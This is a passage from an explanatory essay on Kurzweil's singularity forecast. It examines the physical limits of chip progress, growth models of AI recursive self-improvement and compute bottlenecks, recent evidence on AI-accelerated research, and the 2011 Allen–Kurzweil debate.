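where C is its capacitance (the charge it stores per volt), V is the voltage and f is the number of times it switches per second. If engineers shrink every dimension of a transistor by a factor k and lower the voltage by the same factor, C and V both fall by k, while f can rise by k. Power per transistor then falls by k<sup>2</sup>. Since k<sup>2</sup> times as many transistors fit into the same area, the heat from each square centimetre stays the same.

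This pattern, called Dennard scaling, broke down in the mid-2000s because transistors leak too much current at very low voltages. If V stays fixed while everything else shrinks as before, power per transistor no longer falls, and the heat from each square centimetre rises by k<sup>2</sup>. Manufacturers therefore largely stopped raising clock speeds. MIRI's *Exponential and non-exponential trends in information technology* (2014) points out that clock speeds stopped growing exponentially in 2004, whereas a graph in Kurzweil's 2005 book, based on a 2002 industry forecast, showed this growth continuing until 2016.

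Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years, lasted longer. It has slowed but not stopped, although Modis expected it to level off sooner. Chip designers have also run into a limit on the area that a manufacturing machine can print at once. NVIDIA's recent data-centre GPUs get around this limit by joining two large pieces of silicon, which adds both transistors and cost.

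More of the improvement now comes from specialisation. Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues (2026) studied 102 NVIDIA data-centre GPUs in *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* NVIDIA added circuits for 16-bit arithmetic in 2016 and Tensor Cores, which multiply small grids of numbers, in 2017. Each of the first Tensor Cores could do 64 multiplications and additions per clock cycle. Together these changes raised 16-bit performance roughly tenfold. From 2007 to 2025, 16-bit performance per dollar rose by an average of 41 percent a year, and 32-bit performance per dollar by 31 percent. Some estimates of GPU progress are nearly twice as high because they compare 16-bit operations on old chips with 4-bit operations on new ones. Growth from using fewer bits is nearly exhausted, since engineers can only go from four bits to two and then to one.

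### Better chips or more money?

The total computing power available for AI has grown much faster than price-performance. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, estimates the sales, prices and speeds of 24 AI chips. It multiplies the number of operations by their length in bits, so switching to shorter numbers doesn't by itself count as an improvement. By this measure, the average dollar spent on AI chips bought about 2.5 times as much performance at the end of 2025 as at the start of 2023. The fitted trend is growth of 49 percent a year, or a doubling every 1.7 years.

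Over the same period, quarterly spending on these chips rose about sixteenfold in constant dollars, from $3.8 billion to $60 billion. Together with the gain in computing power per dollar, this increased the computing power bought each quarter roughly fortyfold. That is about 5.3 doublings, of which 1.3 came from better value and 4 from higher spending.

Only the gain in computing power per dollar supports Kurzweil's law, because the V in his equations is computing power per unit of cost. A company that buys sixteen times as many identical chips gets sixteen times the computing power, but no more per dollar. The term for growing resources in his equations implies that extra spending should make later chips improve faster, but the sixteenfold increase has not clearly had that effect. An earlier Epoch AI analysis found a doubling time of 2.1 years for GPUs used in machine learning, which is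 within the newer figure's uncertainty range of 1.4 to 2.3 years. Sandberg and Bostrom's 2008 estimate, as AI Impacts reports it, was a tenfold gain every 5.6 years, which is also a doubling every 1.7 years. These studies measure different kinds of computing, but none suggests that the doubling time has kept shrinking.

Some of the growth also comes from using more electricity. According to Del Sozzo and colleagues, the power rating of NVIDIA's best data-centre GPU rose from 171 watts in 2007 to 1,100 watts for the B300 in 2025. Figures for computing per dollar usually leave this out because they count only the purchase price, as Our World in Data notes of its own chart in *GPU computational performance per dollar* (2025). NVIDIA's H100, from 2022, does about 2 × 10<sup>15</sup> 8-bit operations per second on 700 watts. The B300 does 4.5 × 10<sup>15</sup> on 1,100 watts, so over three years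 speed more than doubled, but operations per joule rose by only about 45 percent.

### How much energy must a computation use?

Rolf Landauer, a physicist at IBM, showed in 1961 that erasing information has a minimum cost in energy. A bit can be in either of two physical states, 0 or 1. Erasing it means putting it into one chosen state, whatever state it was in before, which lowers its entropy by k ln 2, where k is Boltzmann's constant. Total entropy cannot fall, so the surroundings must absorb heat of at least

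kT ln 2

where T is the temperature in kelvin. At body temperature, 310 kelvin, this is (1.38 × 10<sup>−23</sup>) × 310 × 0.693, or about 3 × 10<sup>−21</sup> joules. Physicists have since confirmed the bound in experiments with microscopic beads.

The B300 uses 1,100 watts to perform 4.5 × 10<sup>15</sup> 8-bit operations per second, so each operation takes 2.4 × 10<sup>−13</sup> joules, about 80 million times Landauer's bound for one bit. A human brain uses about 20 watts. If it performs 10<sup>16</sup> operations per second, as Kurzweil assumes, each takes 2 × 10<sup>−15</sup> joules, about 700,000 times the bound. On this assumption, a brain is around 120 times as efficient as the B300, but estimates of how much a brain computes differ by many orders of magnitude.

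The figure of 80 million overstates the room for improvement in ordinary chips. An 8-bit multiplication takes several hundred logic gates, each of which typically erases about one bit. Gates also need something like 60 kT per switch, instead of the theoretical 0.7 kT, to work reliably despite thermal noise. Together these raise the realistic minimum energy roughly 20,000-fold, so ordinary circuits could become about 4,000 times more efficient. This rough estimate ignores the energy needed to move data, which would reduce the figure further.

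Cooling a chip lowers the bound by lowering T, but pumping the heat back out to room temperature uses at least as much energy as the cooling saves. Reversible computing avoids erasing bits by keeping enough information to run each step backwards. In principle it has no minimum energy per operation, but to save energy it needs slower switching and more circuitry. Nobody has yet built a reversible processor that can compete with an ordinary one.

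### Moving data, removing heat and the speed of light

In most AI work, fetching numbers from memory takes far more energy than multiplying them. To send a bit, a chip has to charge a wire, and the energy needed grows with the wire's length. Smaller transistors reduce the energy needed for arithmetic, but they don't bring the memory chips much closer. *Computational Challenges on the Road to AGI* (Hennessy, 2026) puts the energy for reading from a separate memory chip at 1,300 to 2,600 picojoules (trillionths of a joule). A 32-bit multiplication in the same generation of technology took about 4 picojoules. Memory stacked right beside the processor has since reduced the energy needed for reading, but reading still takes more than multiplying.

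Del Sozzo and colleagues found that memory bandwidth per dollar has improved by less than 8 percent a year, where bandwidth is the amount of data a chip can fetch per second. Arithmetic has improved about five times as fast. A B300 chip can fetch roughly 8 × 10<sup>12</sup> bytes per second, so it must use each byte in more than 500 operations to keep its 8-bit circuits busy. Programs that cannot reuse data that much leave the circuits idle, so faster arithmetic does not speed them up.

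Heat limits how densely engineers can pack a computer. The B300 gives off 1,100 watts from about 16 square centimetres of silicon. That is about 70 watts per square centimetre, ten times the figure for a kitchen hotplate. Liquid cooling can remove this much heat and somewhat more. Building in three dimensions makes the problem much worse, because each extra layer adds heat but hardly any outer surface.

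The speed of light is a much weaker constraint. In one tick of a 2-gigahertz clock, light travels 15 centimetres, so a processor cannot wait for distant data at every step. But a brain has delays too. Signals in its fastest nerve fibres travel at about 100 metres per second and take more than a millisecond to cross it. In one millisecond, light in an optical fibre travels 200 kilometres, so a computer the size of a small country could coordinate its parts about as quickly as a brain does.

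### Is hardware progress about to end?

Tim Dettmers, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University who has worked on running AI models at low precision, thinks these limits are already close. In his December 2025 essay *Why AGI Will Not Happen*, he argues that GPU performance per dollar peaked around 2018. Since then, in his view, manufacturers have relied on features they can add only once, including Tensor Cores, faster memory, and 8-bit and 4-bit arithmetic. He expects improvements in how engineers connect chips within a data centre to run out in 2026 or 2027.

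This matters for AI because, he argues, each equal step in performance takes exponentially more computing. While GPUs improved exponentially, developers could make each step at roughly the same cost. Without better GPUs, the cost must grow exponentially, and he expected this approach to last one or two more years. He also compares computers with brains, which he thinks cannot grow any larger because a pregnant woman could not supply enough energy for both her own brain and a larger fetal one.

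The claim that progress ended in 2018 is wrong by Epoch's measure. NVIDIA's GB300, which went on sale in 2025, costs about 5.5 times as much as its P100 did in 2016 but delivers about 200 times the performance, a 37-fold gain per dollar. The chips bought in 2025 offered 91 percent more performance per dollar than those bought in 2024. Dettmers could reply that one-off features produced these gains, and he is right that shorter numbers can't provide many more gains. But Kurzweil's theory of successive S-curves predicts such a series of separate improvements. To show that the series is over, Dettmers would have to show that no other kind of improvement is left, which a list of past ones can't do. The comparison with pregnancy is also weak, since a one-gigawatt data centre uses as much power as fifty million brains.

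Dan Fu, a computer scientist at the University of California, San Diego, replied that developers waste most of the computing power they already have. According to *Research POV* (2025), a summary by Together AI, where Fu also works, large training runs often use only about 20 percent of a chip's peak arithmetic speed, and running a finished model often uses less than 10 percent. Fu also pointed out that the models of the time had been trained on older chips, so they did not yet reflect the newest hardware. Better software could recover some of the lost speed. But going from 20 percent to 100 percent would be a fivefold gain, equal to about four years of hardware progress at Epoch's rate, and developers could make it only once.

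Kurzweil expected flat silicon chips to reach their limit around 2020 and a new technology to take over. He told the Computer History Museum that it would be three-dimensional molecular computing with self-assembling circuits. The Scientific American article also mentions carbon nanotubes, optical computing, and cubes with thousands of layers of circuits. By December 2026, manufacturers routinely stacked memory chips, but the main AI processors still did their arithmetic in silicon, and no molecular or nanotube processor had replaced them.

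Heat is one reason why. A cube with a thousand layers, each producing as much heat as a B300 chip, would have to shed about 70,000 watts through every square centimetre of its base, roughly ten times what the same area of the Sun's surface emits. The cube could work only if each layer used far less energy, so three-dimensional computing depends on improvements in energy efficiency, which have been slow in recent chips.

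Singularitarians also cite the physicist Seth Lloyd, who calculated in 2000 how fast any computer could run. Quantum mechanics sets a minimum time for a system to change from one distinguishable state to another, and the more energy the system has, the shorter this time is. If a one-kilogram computer converted all of its mass into usable energy, it could perform 5 × 10<sup>50</sup> operations per second. At one doubling every 1.7 years, chips would take about two centuries to reach that speed. But Lloyd's computer would be a ball of radiation at about a billion degrees, and he did not suggest that anyone could build or control it. His result shows that fundamental physics allows computers vastly faster than present ones, but it does not show how much of that speed engineers can achieve.

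### Which limits come first

Growth in spending will probably run out first. At the end of 2025, buyers were spending about $240 billion a year on AI chips. If spending kept rising sixteenfold every two and three-quarter years, it would pass $60 trillion a year in 2031, about half of the world's present economic output. Spending growth must slow well before then, and total computing power will grow at a rate closer to that of price-performance once it does.

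Electricity could become scarce even sooner. At about $40,000 per chip, $240 billion buys six million chips. At 1,100 watts each, they would draw 6.6 gigawatts, as much as six or seven large nuclear reactors produce. Another sixteenfold increase would mean adding more than 100 gigawatts of chips every year, over a fifth of average electricity use in the United States. More efficient chips would reduce this, but efficiency would have to improve much faster than it has lately.

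Moving data already limits many programs, and heat already limits how densely engineers can stack processors. The energy needed for switching will become a limit later. Del Sozzo and colleagues found that the best GPUs doubled their 16-bit performance per watt about every 1.6 years from 2007 to 2025. At that rate, ordinary circuits would reach the switching limit around 2045, after improving by a further factor of about 4,000. If that factor is wrong by a factor of ten, the date would move by about five years, and slower progress would delay it further.

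Computers could still become much more powerful than today's. At Epoch's rate, $1,000 would buy 10<sup>16</sup> 8-bit operations per second by the mid-2030s, more than a decade after the formula's date. But Kurzweil's calculation for 2045 requires about 10<sup>26</sup> for the same price, and Epoch's rate would give only about 10<sup>18</sup> by then, a hundred million times too little.

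## Would machines that improve machines set off a runaway?

Machines can be made more capable with faster chips or better algorithms. A program that improved its own algorithms could become more capable without a new chip factory. Good's intelligence explosion and the last stage of Kurzweil's forecast both depend on this kind of repeated self-improvement.

In *The Singularity: A Philosophical Analysis* (2010), the philosopher David Chalmers gave Good's argument the form that most philosophers now discuss. He uses "AI" for a machine of at least human intelligence, "AI+" for one more intelligent than any person, and "AI++" for one as far beyond the cleverest person as that person is beyond a mouse. The argument then has three premises:

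1. There will be AI before long.
2. If there is AI, there will be AI+ soon after.
3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon after.

It follows that there will be AI++. By "before long" Chalmers means within centuries, and by "soon after" within decades, so he claims much less than Kurzweil. Each premise also carries the proviso "absent defeaters". Writing for IEET, a think tank sympathetic to transhumanism, a critic who had heard him present the argument complained that this proviso covers anything that might get in the way. If it did, the argument would be trivially true. But the paper defines a defeater as something that stops a system from using its abilities, such as a war, a ban or a lack of interest. Diminishing returns are not a defeater, so they count against the premises.

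The third premise relies on what Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis: an increase in intelligence brings at least a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent machines. If each machine can design a successor 10 percent more intelligent than itself, then after 25 generations the machines are more than ten times as intelligent as the first. But if the gain halves each time, from 10 percent to 5 and then 2.5, the total gain never exceeds about 21 percent, however many generations follow. Machines design better machines in both cases, but only the first case leads to superintelligence.

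Chalmers supports the thesis with the example of Alan Turing, whose ability to design things was not vastly greater than an average person's. Yet Turing designed a computer, and the average person designs nothing of importance. The example shows that a small difference in ability can matter a great deal in a new field, but not that the next small difference will matter as much after Turing and his successors have made the easier discoveries. Chalmers thought that denying the thesis was perhaps the most promising way to resist his argument. In *The Singularity: A Reply* (2012), he was mildly disappointed that none of the 26 papers he was answering about his article had concentrated on this objection.

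In *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024), David Thorstad, also a philosopher, took up that line of attack, arguing that the hypothesis rests on growth assumptions its defenders have not supported. He argues that ideas become harder to find, that any accelerating process is eventually held back by a part that doesn't speed up, and that more resources may add little intelligence. In chess, for example, decades of exponential growth in computing power brought only a roughly steady rise in ratings. This last point depends on the choice of scale. Every 400 points on the chess scale multiply a player's expected odds by ten, so a steady rise in rating is an exponential rise in the odds of beating a fixed opponent. Intelligence has no natural unit, so it is hard to say what a "proportionate" increase would be. Economists avoid the problem by asking how much research gets done.

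### Can thinking outrun the world?

In his essay *Thinkism* (2008), Kevin Kelly objects that intelligence alone doesn't solve most problems. To find out whether a drug slows ageing, researchers have to give it to living things and wait, and thinking faster doesn't make cells divide faster. Simulations can shorten the wait, but scientists need real experiments to check a simulation's accuracy. A machine that thought a million times faster than a person would therefore spend nearly all its time waiting for results.

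François Chollet, an AI researcher then at Google, made a broader objection in *The Implausibility of Intelligence Explosion* (2017). According to the summary reproduced in Crivello's *Heroes on the Shoulders of Giants*, Chollet holds that intelligence is situational, so a brain works only as part of a system that includes a body, an environment, other people and a culture. He argues that most human intelligence lies outside the brain, in books, tools and institutions, and that the environment currently limits what people can achieve more than their brains do. A better brain in the same environment would therefore soon run into the same limits.

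Chollet accepts that self-improving systems exist. Science is one, because it produces the instruments and mathematics that later scientists use. But he explains in AI Podcast's *François Chollet* that improving one part of a system makes another part the bottleneck. He argues that science has absorbed exponentially more people and money while important discoveries have arrived at a roughly constant rate.

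Chollet had mocked the idea of intelligence as a superpower that lets its holder shape the environment almost supernaturally. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the research institute MIRI, answered in *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (MIRI, 2017) that this describes well how a human looks to a chimpanzee. He also pointed out that Go programs had recently improved very quickly without rewriting themselves.

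Yudkowsky had made the quantitative case earlier, in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), which examines how much a mind gains by using its abilities to improve itself. A human brain is only three or four times the size of a chimpanzee's and shares most of its design, but humans can do far more. Brain tissue uses a lot of energy, and natural selection kept adding it for millions of years, so the benefit of each addition presumably outweighed the energy it used. Yudkowsky considers the history of science a poor guide to the gains from self-improvement because it shows what happens when people add more brains of the same quality.

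Yudkowsky credits better brains for the fact that humans built civilisations and chimpanzees did not. Chollet can credit language, which lets people store what they learn outside their brains and build on it for thousands of years. People 50,000 years ago had brains much like ours but lived by hunting and gathering, which supports Chollet's explanation. However, no chimpanzee has built a civilisation with any amount of help, and this supports Yudkowsky's. Neither fact shows how quickly the returns to intelligence change above the human level.

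### The growth model

Economists have a standard equation for this problem, which Charles Jones introduced in 1995 for economic growth. Let A be the level of AI technology, measured by how much useful work software gets out of a fixed number of chips, and let R be research effort. The growth rate of A is then

(dA/dt)/A = cR<sup>λ</sup>A<sup>−β</sup>

where c is a constant. The exponent λ measures how much extra effort helps. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. If it is 0.5, they make it only 41 percent faster, because they duplicate one another's work. The exponent β measures how quickly ideas become harder to find. If β is 0.5, each doubling of A cuts the growth rate that a given effort produces by 29 percent.

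While people do the research, R depends on how many of them there are. Once AI does all of it, R depends on A, because software that is twice as efficient can run twice as many artificial researchers on the same chips. Replacing R with A gives

(dA/dt)/A = cA<sup>λ−β</sup>

As A rises, its growth rate rises if λ is greater than β and falls if λ is smaller. Each doubling of A takes 2<sup>−(λ−β)</sup> times as long as the one before, which is 0.81 times when λ − β is 0.3 and 1.23 times when it is −0.3. The table assumes that the first doubling takes one year.

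| | λ − β = 0.3 | λ − β = 0 | λ − β = −0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second doubling | 0.81 years | 1 year | 1.23 years |
| Fifth doubling | 0.44 years | 1 year | 2.3 years |
| Tenth doubling | 0.15 years | 1 year | 6.5 years |
| First ten doublings together | 4.7 years | 10 years | 30 years |
| All later doublings included | 5.3 years | no limit | no limit |

The times in the first column shrink fast enough that their sum is finite, at 1/(1 − 0.81), or about 5.3 years. This is the hyperbolic growth that Kurzweil rejected for knowledge, and the exponent a in his equation is 1 + λ − β. In practice, A would within a few years reach whatever limit physics and mathematics impose. In the last column A also grows indefinitely, but more and more slowly, and each doubling of the elapsed time eventually multiplies A by about ten. Progress can therefore slow down even if research is fully automated.

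The objections of Thorstad and Chollet fit into the model as a third exponent, γ. If better AI raises research effort only in proportion to A<sup>γ</sup>, growth accelerates only if γλ is greater than β. A bottleneck that AI can't relieve pushes γ towards zero. Chalmers's proportionality thesis is roughly the claim that γλ is at least β.

### How fast do ideas become harder to find?

The ratio λ/β can be calculated without measuring λ and β separately. If a technology has improved at a steady rate while research effort grew, the extra effort must have exactly offset the growing difficulty. The ratio then equals the growth rate of A divided by the growth rate of R, which is the number of times the technology doubles for each doubling of effort. A ratio above 1 means λ is greater than β.

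The best-known evidence comes from *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020), which found that research productivity, or progress per unit of effort, had fallen in almost every area studied. Keeping computer chips on pace with Moore's law took 18 times as many researchers in 2014 as in the early 1970s, which means research productivity in that field fell by about 7 percent a year.

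In the model, this figure supports a runaway, although sceptics such as Thorstad cite it as evidence against one. An 18-fold increase in effort is about 4.2 doublings, and the number of transistors on a chip doubled about 21 times over the same four decades. That puts λ/β at about 5, well above 1. Research productivity fell a lot because the technology had improved a millionfold. For the United States economy as a whole, Bloom and colleagues put β at about 3 with λ at 1, so the ratio is only about 0.3.

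The ratio for chips doesn't mean that a hardware runaway was ever likely. A chip with twice as many transistors does not do twice as much chip research, new factories take years to build, and hardware has physical limits. Improving software doesn't require building factories. *Estimating Idea Production* (Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, 2024) studied chess programs, while *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* (Davidson and Houlden, 2025) used programs that recognise images. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025) made estimates for both image recognition and language models. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) compares these with a new estimate, based mainly on the falling cost of running a language model at a fixed level of performance.

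| Technology | λ/β | Range | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess programs | 0.83 | 0.53 to 1.12 | Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho |
| Image recognition | 1.2 | 0.4 to 3.6 | Davidson and Houlden |
| Image recognition | 1.26 | 0.73 to 2.09 | Ho and Whitfill |
| Language models | 1.89 | 1.07 to 3.21 | Ho and Whitfill |
| Language models, mainly running costs | 1.07 | 0.45 to 2.52 | Tadepalli |

Most of the central estimates are slightly above 1, and all but one of the ranges include 1. The main difficulty is estimating the numerator, which depends on how fast AI algorithms improve. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) lists estimates from 1.5 times a year, for small models, to 10 times a year. The number of staff at leading AI companies has grown about 2.3 times a year. Dividing the logarithm of the first rate by the logarithm of the second gives a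 λ/β from 0.5 to 2.7, so the result could be either progress that fades out or a violent runaway.

Tadepalli also argues that a ratio above 1 is not enough. The standard equation adds up research effort as if enough weak researchers could replace one excellent one, but no number of first-year students can replace a leading scientist. His model therefore separates efficiency, which is how much work AI gets from each chip on the tasks it can do, from capability, which is the share of research tasks it can do at all. In his model, a runaway requires both to improve fast enough. If only efficiency improves, the tasks left to people limit the pace of research, and if only capability improves, a fixed number of artificial researchers has to cover more and more tasks.

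Tadepalli estimates capability from the length of the tasks that AI can complete. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, measures this length by the time a skilled person needs for the task. The length has doubled about every 131 days since 2023. Tadepalli assumes that long tasks are rarer than short ones in a regular pattern, so that each doubling automates about 60 percent of the work people still do. He attributes a little under half of the trend to better software and the rest to more computing power. On these figures, capability improves about 3.5 times as fast as a runaway requires, but efficiency improves only 1.07 times as fast as required.

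Tadepalli drew all the inputs at random from their plausible ranges 200,000 times, and 49 percent of the draws produced a runaway. He warns that 49 percent isn't the probability of a runaway, because the ranges only span the published evidence. Efficiency was the tighter constraint in 80 percent of draws. The model also leaves out the computing power that researchers need for experiments and training, and including it could only make a runaway harder to set off.

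### Could a shortage of computing power stop it?

An experiment on an AI model is itself a program, so it avoids most of the waiting that Kelly described. But it needs chips, and improving software alone doesn't produce more of them. In *Three types of intelligence explosion*, Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill distinguish this software loop from two slower ones, one in which AI also improves chip technology and another in which it builds more chip factories as well. The dispute of 2025 and 2026 is about whether the software loop can run without the other two.

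Economists describe how far one input can replace another with a formula that, in its simplest form, is

Y = [½K<sup>ρ</sup> + ½L<sup>ρ</sup>]<sup>1/ρ</sup>

Here Y is the speed of progress, K is the computing power available for experiments and L is the amount of thinking that goes into research. All three equal 1 today. If ρ is negative, L<sup>ρ</sup> shrinks towards zero as L grows, so adding researchers alone, however many or brilliant, never raises Y above 2<sup>1/|ρ|</sup>. This ceiling is about 6 times today's speed if ρ is −0.4, 32 times if it is −0.2 and about 1,000 times if it is −0.1.

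Epoch AI, whose chip estimates appeared in the previous section, used this formula to argue for a bottleneck. Nobody had a good estimate of ρ for AI research, so Epoch used an estimate for labour and machinery in American manufacturing, which corresponds to a ρ of about −0.4. With that value, a software runaway would end before efficiency had improved tenfold.

Tom Davidson, a researcher at Forethought, which studies the transition to advanced AI, replied in the organization's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). He argued that factory statistics cover changes of about a factor of two in the ratio of workers to machines, whereas a runaway would change it by many factors of ten. The statistics also reflect the effect of adding workers, not of making them smarter or faster. And better algorithms, he wrote, reduce the computing power each experiment needs,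 so more experiments would be run on the same number of chips.

A sceptic can answer that experiments on small models are not very informative, and that the useful experiments, whose number would stay fixed, need models nearly as large as the biggest of the day. Davidson replies that the number of these large experiments has fallen over the past ten years, because the largest training runs grew faster than the world's supply of AI chips, and that algorithms kept improving anyway. This is his strongest point. His preferred range for ρ, from −0.2 to 0, has weaker support. It is based on his judgement, after talking to AI researchers, that unlimited genius could speed up progress at least tenfold and probably thirtyfold, and a sceptic need not share that judgement.

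In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to measure how easily computing power and researchers can replace each other in AI research. Economists call this the elasticity of substitution, σ, which equals 1/(1 − ρ). More research effort can make up for a shortage of computing power if σ is above 1, but eventually can't if σ is below 1. Whitfill and Wu collected data on staff, salaries, chip rental prices and computing power at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Computing became much cheaper relative to researchers over this period, so if the companies responded by using far more computing per researcher, that would suggest the two are easy to substitute.

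Whitfill and Wu got opposite results depending on what they counted. When they counted raw computing power, σ was 2.58, so a shortage of chips would not prevent a runaway. When they counted the number of experiments near the size of the largest models, σ was about zero, so extra thinking without extra experiments would achieve nothing. In that case, a runaway would require β to be negative, meaning that ideas become easier to find as technology advances. But then human researchers could set off a runaway without AI.

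The second answer is especially fragile. Whitfill and Wu had only 27 observations and no figures for how each company divided its computing power between research and training. They assumed a ratio of one to three for every company in every year, based on a news report about OpenAI in 2024. This assumption holds the number of large experiments constant, and they acknowledge that their estimate could be badly wrong if the true ratio changed. According to a later Epoch AI estimate, which Cunningham and colleagues cite, about 90 percent of OpenAI's research and development computing in 2024 went to experiments and only 10 percent to final training runs. Ho and Whitfill concluded that old data would not settle the matter and that researchers need experiments. For example, a company could randomly give some teams extra staff and others extra chips, then compare their progress.

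Chips could also limit software in a second way. Cunningham and colleagues cite findings that algorithms have improved faster for very large models than for small ones. Some of the best ideas pay off only at great scale. If companies stopped building larger computers, researchers might still find such ideas but gain little from them. But perhaps researchers found ideas suited to large computers because they expected to have such computers, and would otherwise have found different ideas.

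Davidson put the chance of a large software runaway at 10 to 40 percent. He defined it as a 100,000-fold gain in effective training compute within a year, without new hardware. Davidson and Houlden gave automated research about a 60 percent chance of compressing more than three years of AI progress into one, but only about a 20 percent chance of compressing more than ten. Even the larger speed-up would not be a singularity in Kurzweil's sense, but it would leave governments and companies very little time to react.

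### Has AI research begun to accelerate?

By 2026 AI systems were doing enough research for economists to estimate γ, the strength of the link between better AI and more research. Cunningham and colleagues used Epoch AI's index of AI capabilities and took λ/β to be about 1, since algorithmic efficiency and research effort had both roughly tripled each year. On that assumption, progress keeps accelerating on its own if each additional point on the index makes research at least 15 percent more productive.

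Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, when it was unclear whether AI helped engineers at all. Its Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher, and in 2026 engineers at the company reported that AI made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is 9 percent per point. Reaching the threshold would have taken about a ninefold gain, so the model's γ was about 0.6 when it needed to be 1. The true figure is probably lower, because people tend to overestimate how much AI helps them and because engineers' work is only one input to research. But 0.6 is an average over a period in which AI became much more useful, so the latest models may contribute more per point than earlier ones did.

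Google has also automated part of its research. In a safety report on its new Gemini 4 model, Argon, the company said AI agents wrote most of its production code and fixed bugs, but people still had to review changes before submission, the Chinese news site Phoenix reported in *布林称谷歌Gemini 4模型开始自助研发* (2026).

Automating one part of research has a limited effect on its overall speed. If writing code took half of a researcher's time and AI cut that to nothing, the research would go only twice as fast. Further gains would require AI to take over other tasks, such as deciding what to try and interpreting the results. So the share of code that AI writes does not measure γ and has no bearing on λ or β.

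Google's leaders have described a stronger effect. According to Phoenix, co-founder Sergey Brin said in October 2026 that AI development there was speeding up and that models had begun to help build their successors. The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026) reports that, in an interview published on 29 November, DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the lab's growing capabilities. The article describes this as AI helping scientists design, train and debug new models, a much weaker claim than Good's.

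Neither statement is good evidence of a runaway. AI can be a major input to research, as electricity is, without making progress accelerate. A faster release schedule would be poor evidence of acceleration, because a company can also release models more often by hiring more people or making each step smaller. Neither executive's remarks include measurements for estimating λ or β.

Cunningham and colleagues list some actual measurements. In one, Favaro and Clark, writing for Anthropic in 2026, compared AI with human researchers at making decisions in AI research. Claude models released in 2025 did better than the people half the time, and in April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview did so 64 percent of the time. Better decisions should let a laboratory learn more from the same chips, as Davidson expects. But a win rate does not measure how much computing power better decisions save, so we cannot calculate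 ρ from it. We cannot calculate λ or β from it either, because they depend on how much faster a whole laboratory advances with more researchers and how much harder its next problems are.

OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing used to run AI coding tools had grown 100-fold in six months. Research effort may therefore be growing faster than the yearly tripling that Cunningham and colleagues assumed. If algorithms haven't improved faster in response, λ/β is below 1, and each point on the index would have to make research more than 15 percent more productive to sustain an acceleration. Economists can't yet check this because the companies haven't published how fast their algorithms now improve or how they divide their spending among researchers, experiments and running AI.

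## How have the dated forecasts and the objections to them fared?

In October 2011, MIT Technology Review published *The Singularity Isn't Near*, by Paul Allen and Mark Greaves, and soon afterwards a reply by Kurzweil. The two sides disagreed about both when and how machines would match human intelligence. In the fifteen years since, AI has developed in a way that neither side expected.

### The argument of 2011

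Allen and Greaves thought a singularity might happen one day, but not by 2045. *Ray Kurzweil vs. Paul Allen* (2011) reprints the main passages. They wrote that Kurzweil's law is an assertion about past rates of progress, not a physical law, and that such laws "will work until they don't". They argued that faster hardware would only run existing software faster. Human-level intelligence would need new software, which "requires a prior scientific understanding of the foundations of human cognition", and they thought scientists had only begun to gain that understanding.

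AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn't Near* sets out the argument. People could get the software by understanding the brain in detail, duplicating a brain, or building something equivalent from scratch. Allen and Greaves thought all three unlikely by 2045. Understanding the brain depends on irregular, unpredictable discoveries, such as that of long-term potentiation, the lasting strengthening of synapses after heavy use. To duplicate a brain, scientists would need to know how the scanned parts behave, and they mostly didn't. AI research seemed far from building an equivalent from scratch and wasn't obviously speeding up.

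They expected all this to stay slow because of the complexity brake. In a passage quoted in The Dish's *The Pace Of Progress* (2011), they argued that the closer scientists look at the brain, the more variation they find among its neurons. In the growth model of the previous section, this amounts to a large β, so even exponentially growing effort need not produce exponentially growing knowledge. They concluded that at the end of the century people would still be wondering whether the singularity was near.

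AI Impacts points out that Allen and Greaves never measured how fast neuroscience or AI was advancing, or how far either had to go, so "slow" and "far" could not yield a date. The biologist P. Z. Myers had made the same complaint about Kurzweil a year before Allen and Greaves wrote. In *Kurzweil still doesn't understand the brain* (2010), he objected that Kurzweil gave no baseline for the exponential growth he claimed in knowledge of the brain and had no way to measure how much scientists already knew.

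Kurzweil replied that Allen had misread his plan. He wanted to learn how each type of neuron works and how the brain's modules connect, and then use the brain's methods in AI, rather than simulate a whole brain from the bottom up without understanding it. He also said that much of AI had progressed without significant insight into the brain, a point that turned out to matter more than the rest of his reply. He argued that the brain's design must be much simpler than Allen supposed, because it has to fit in the genome.

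### Does a small genome mean a simple brain?

Allen wrote that every structure and circuit in the brain is unique. Kurzweil called this impossible, because specifying such a brain would take hundreds of trillions of bytes and the genome holds far less. The human genome has about three billion base pairs, each of which can be one of four kinds and so carries two bits, for a total of six billion bits, or roughly 800 million bytes. Much of it is repetitive, and Kurzweil estimated that it would compress to about 50 million bytes. He assigned half of that to the brain, which gave 25 million bytes, or about a million lines of code. His other estimates include 23 million bytes, in Edge's *One Half an Argument*, and 30 to 100 million for the whole genome, in his *Response to 'The Singularity Is Always Near'*. He argued that so little information can specify a brain because the brain's design is repetitive: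 the cortex, for example, repeats a basic pattern-recognising module about a billion times.

Myers, in *Ray Kurzweil Does Not Understand the Brain*, called the premise "utterly false". He argued that the genome holds molecular tools and some conditional logic for using them, and that the brain emerges as billions of cells interact with one another and their surroundings. One of his examples is RHEB, a protein of 184 amino acids, which Kurzweil's arithmetic would reduce to about 12 bytes of code. Biologists learned what RHEB does through experiments in which they changed one protein and watched others, and they could not have inferred it from the sequence.

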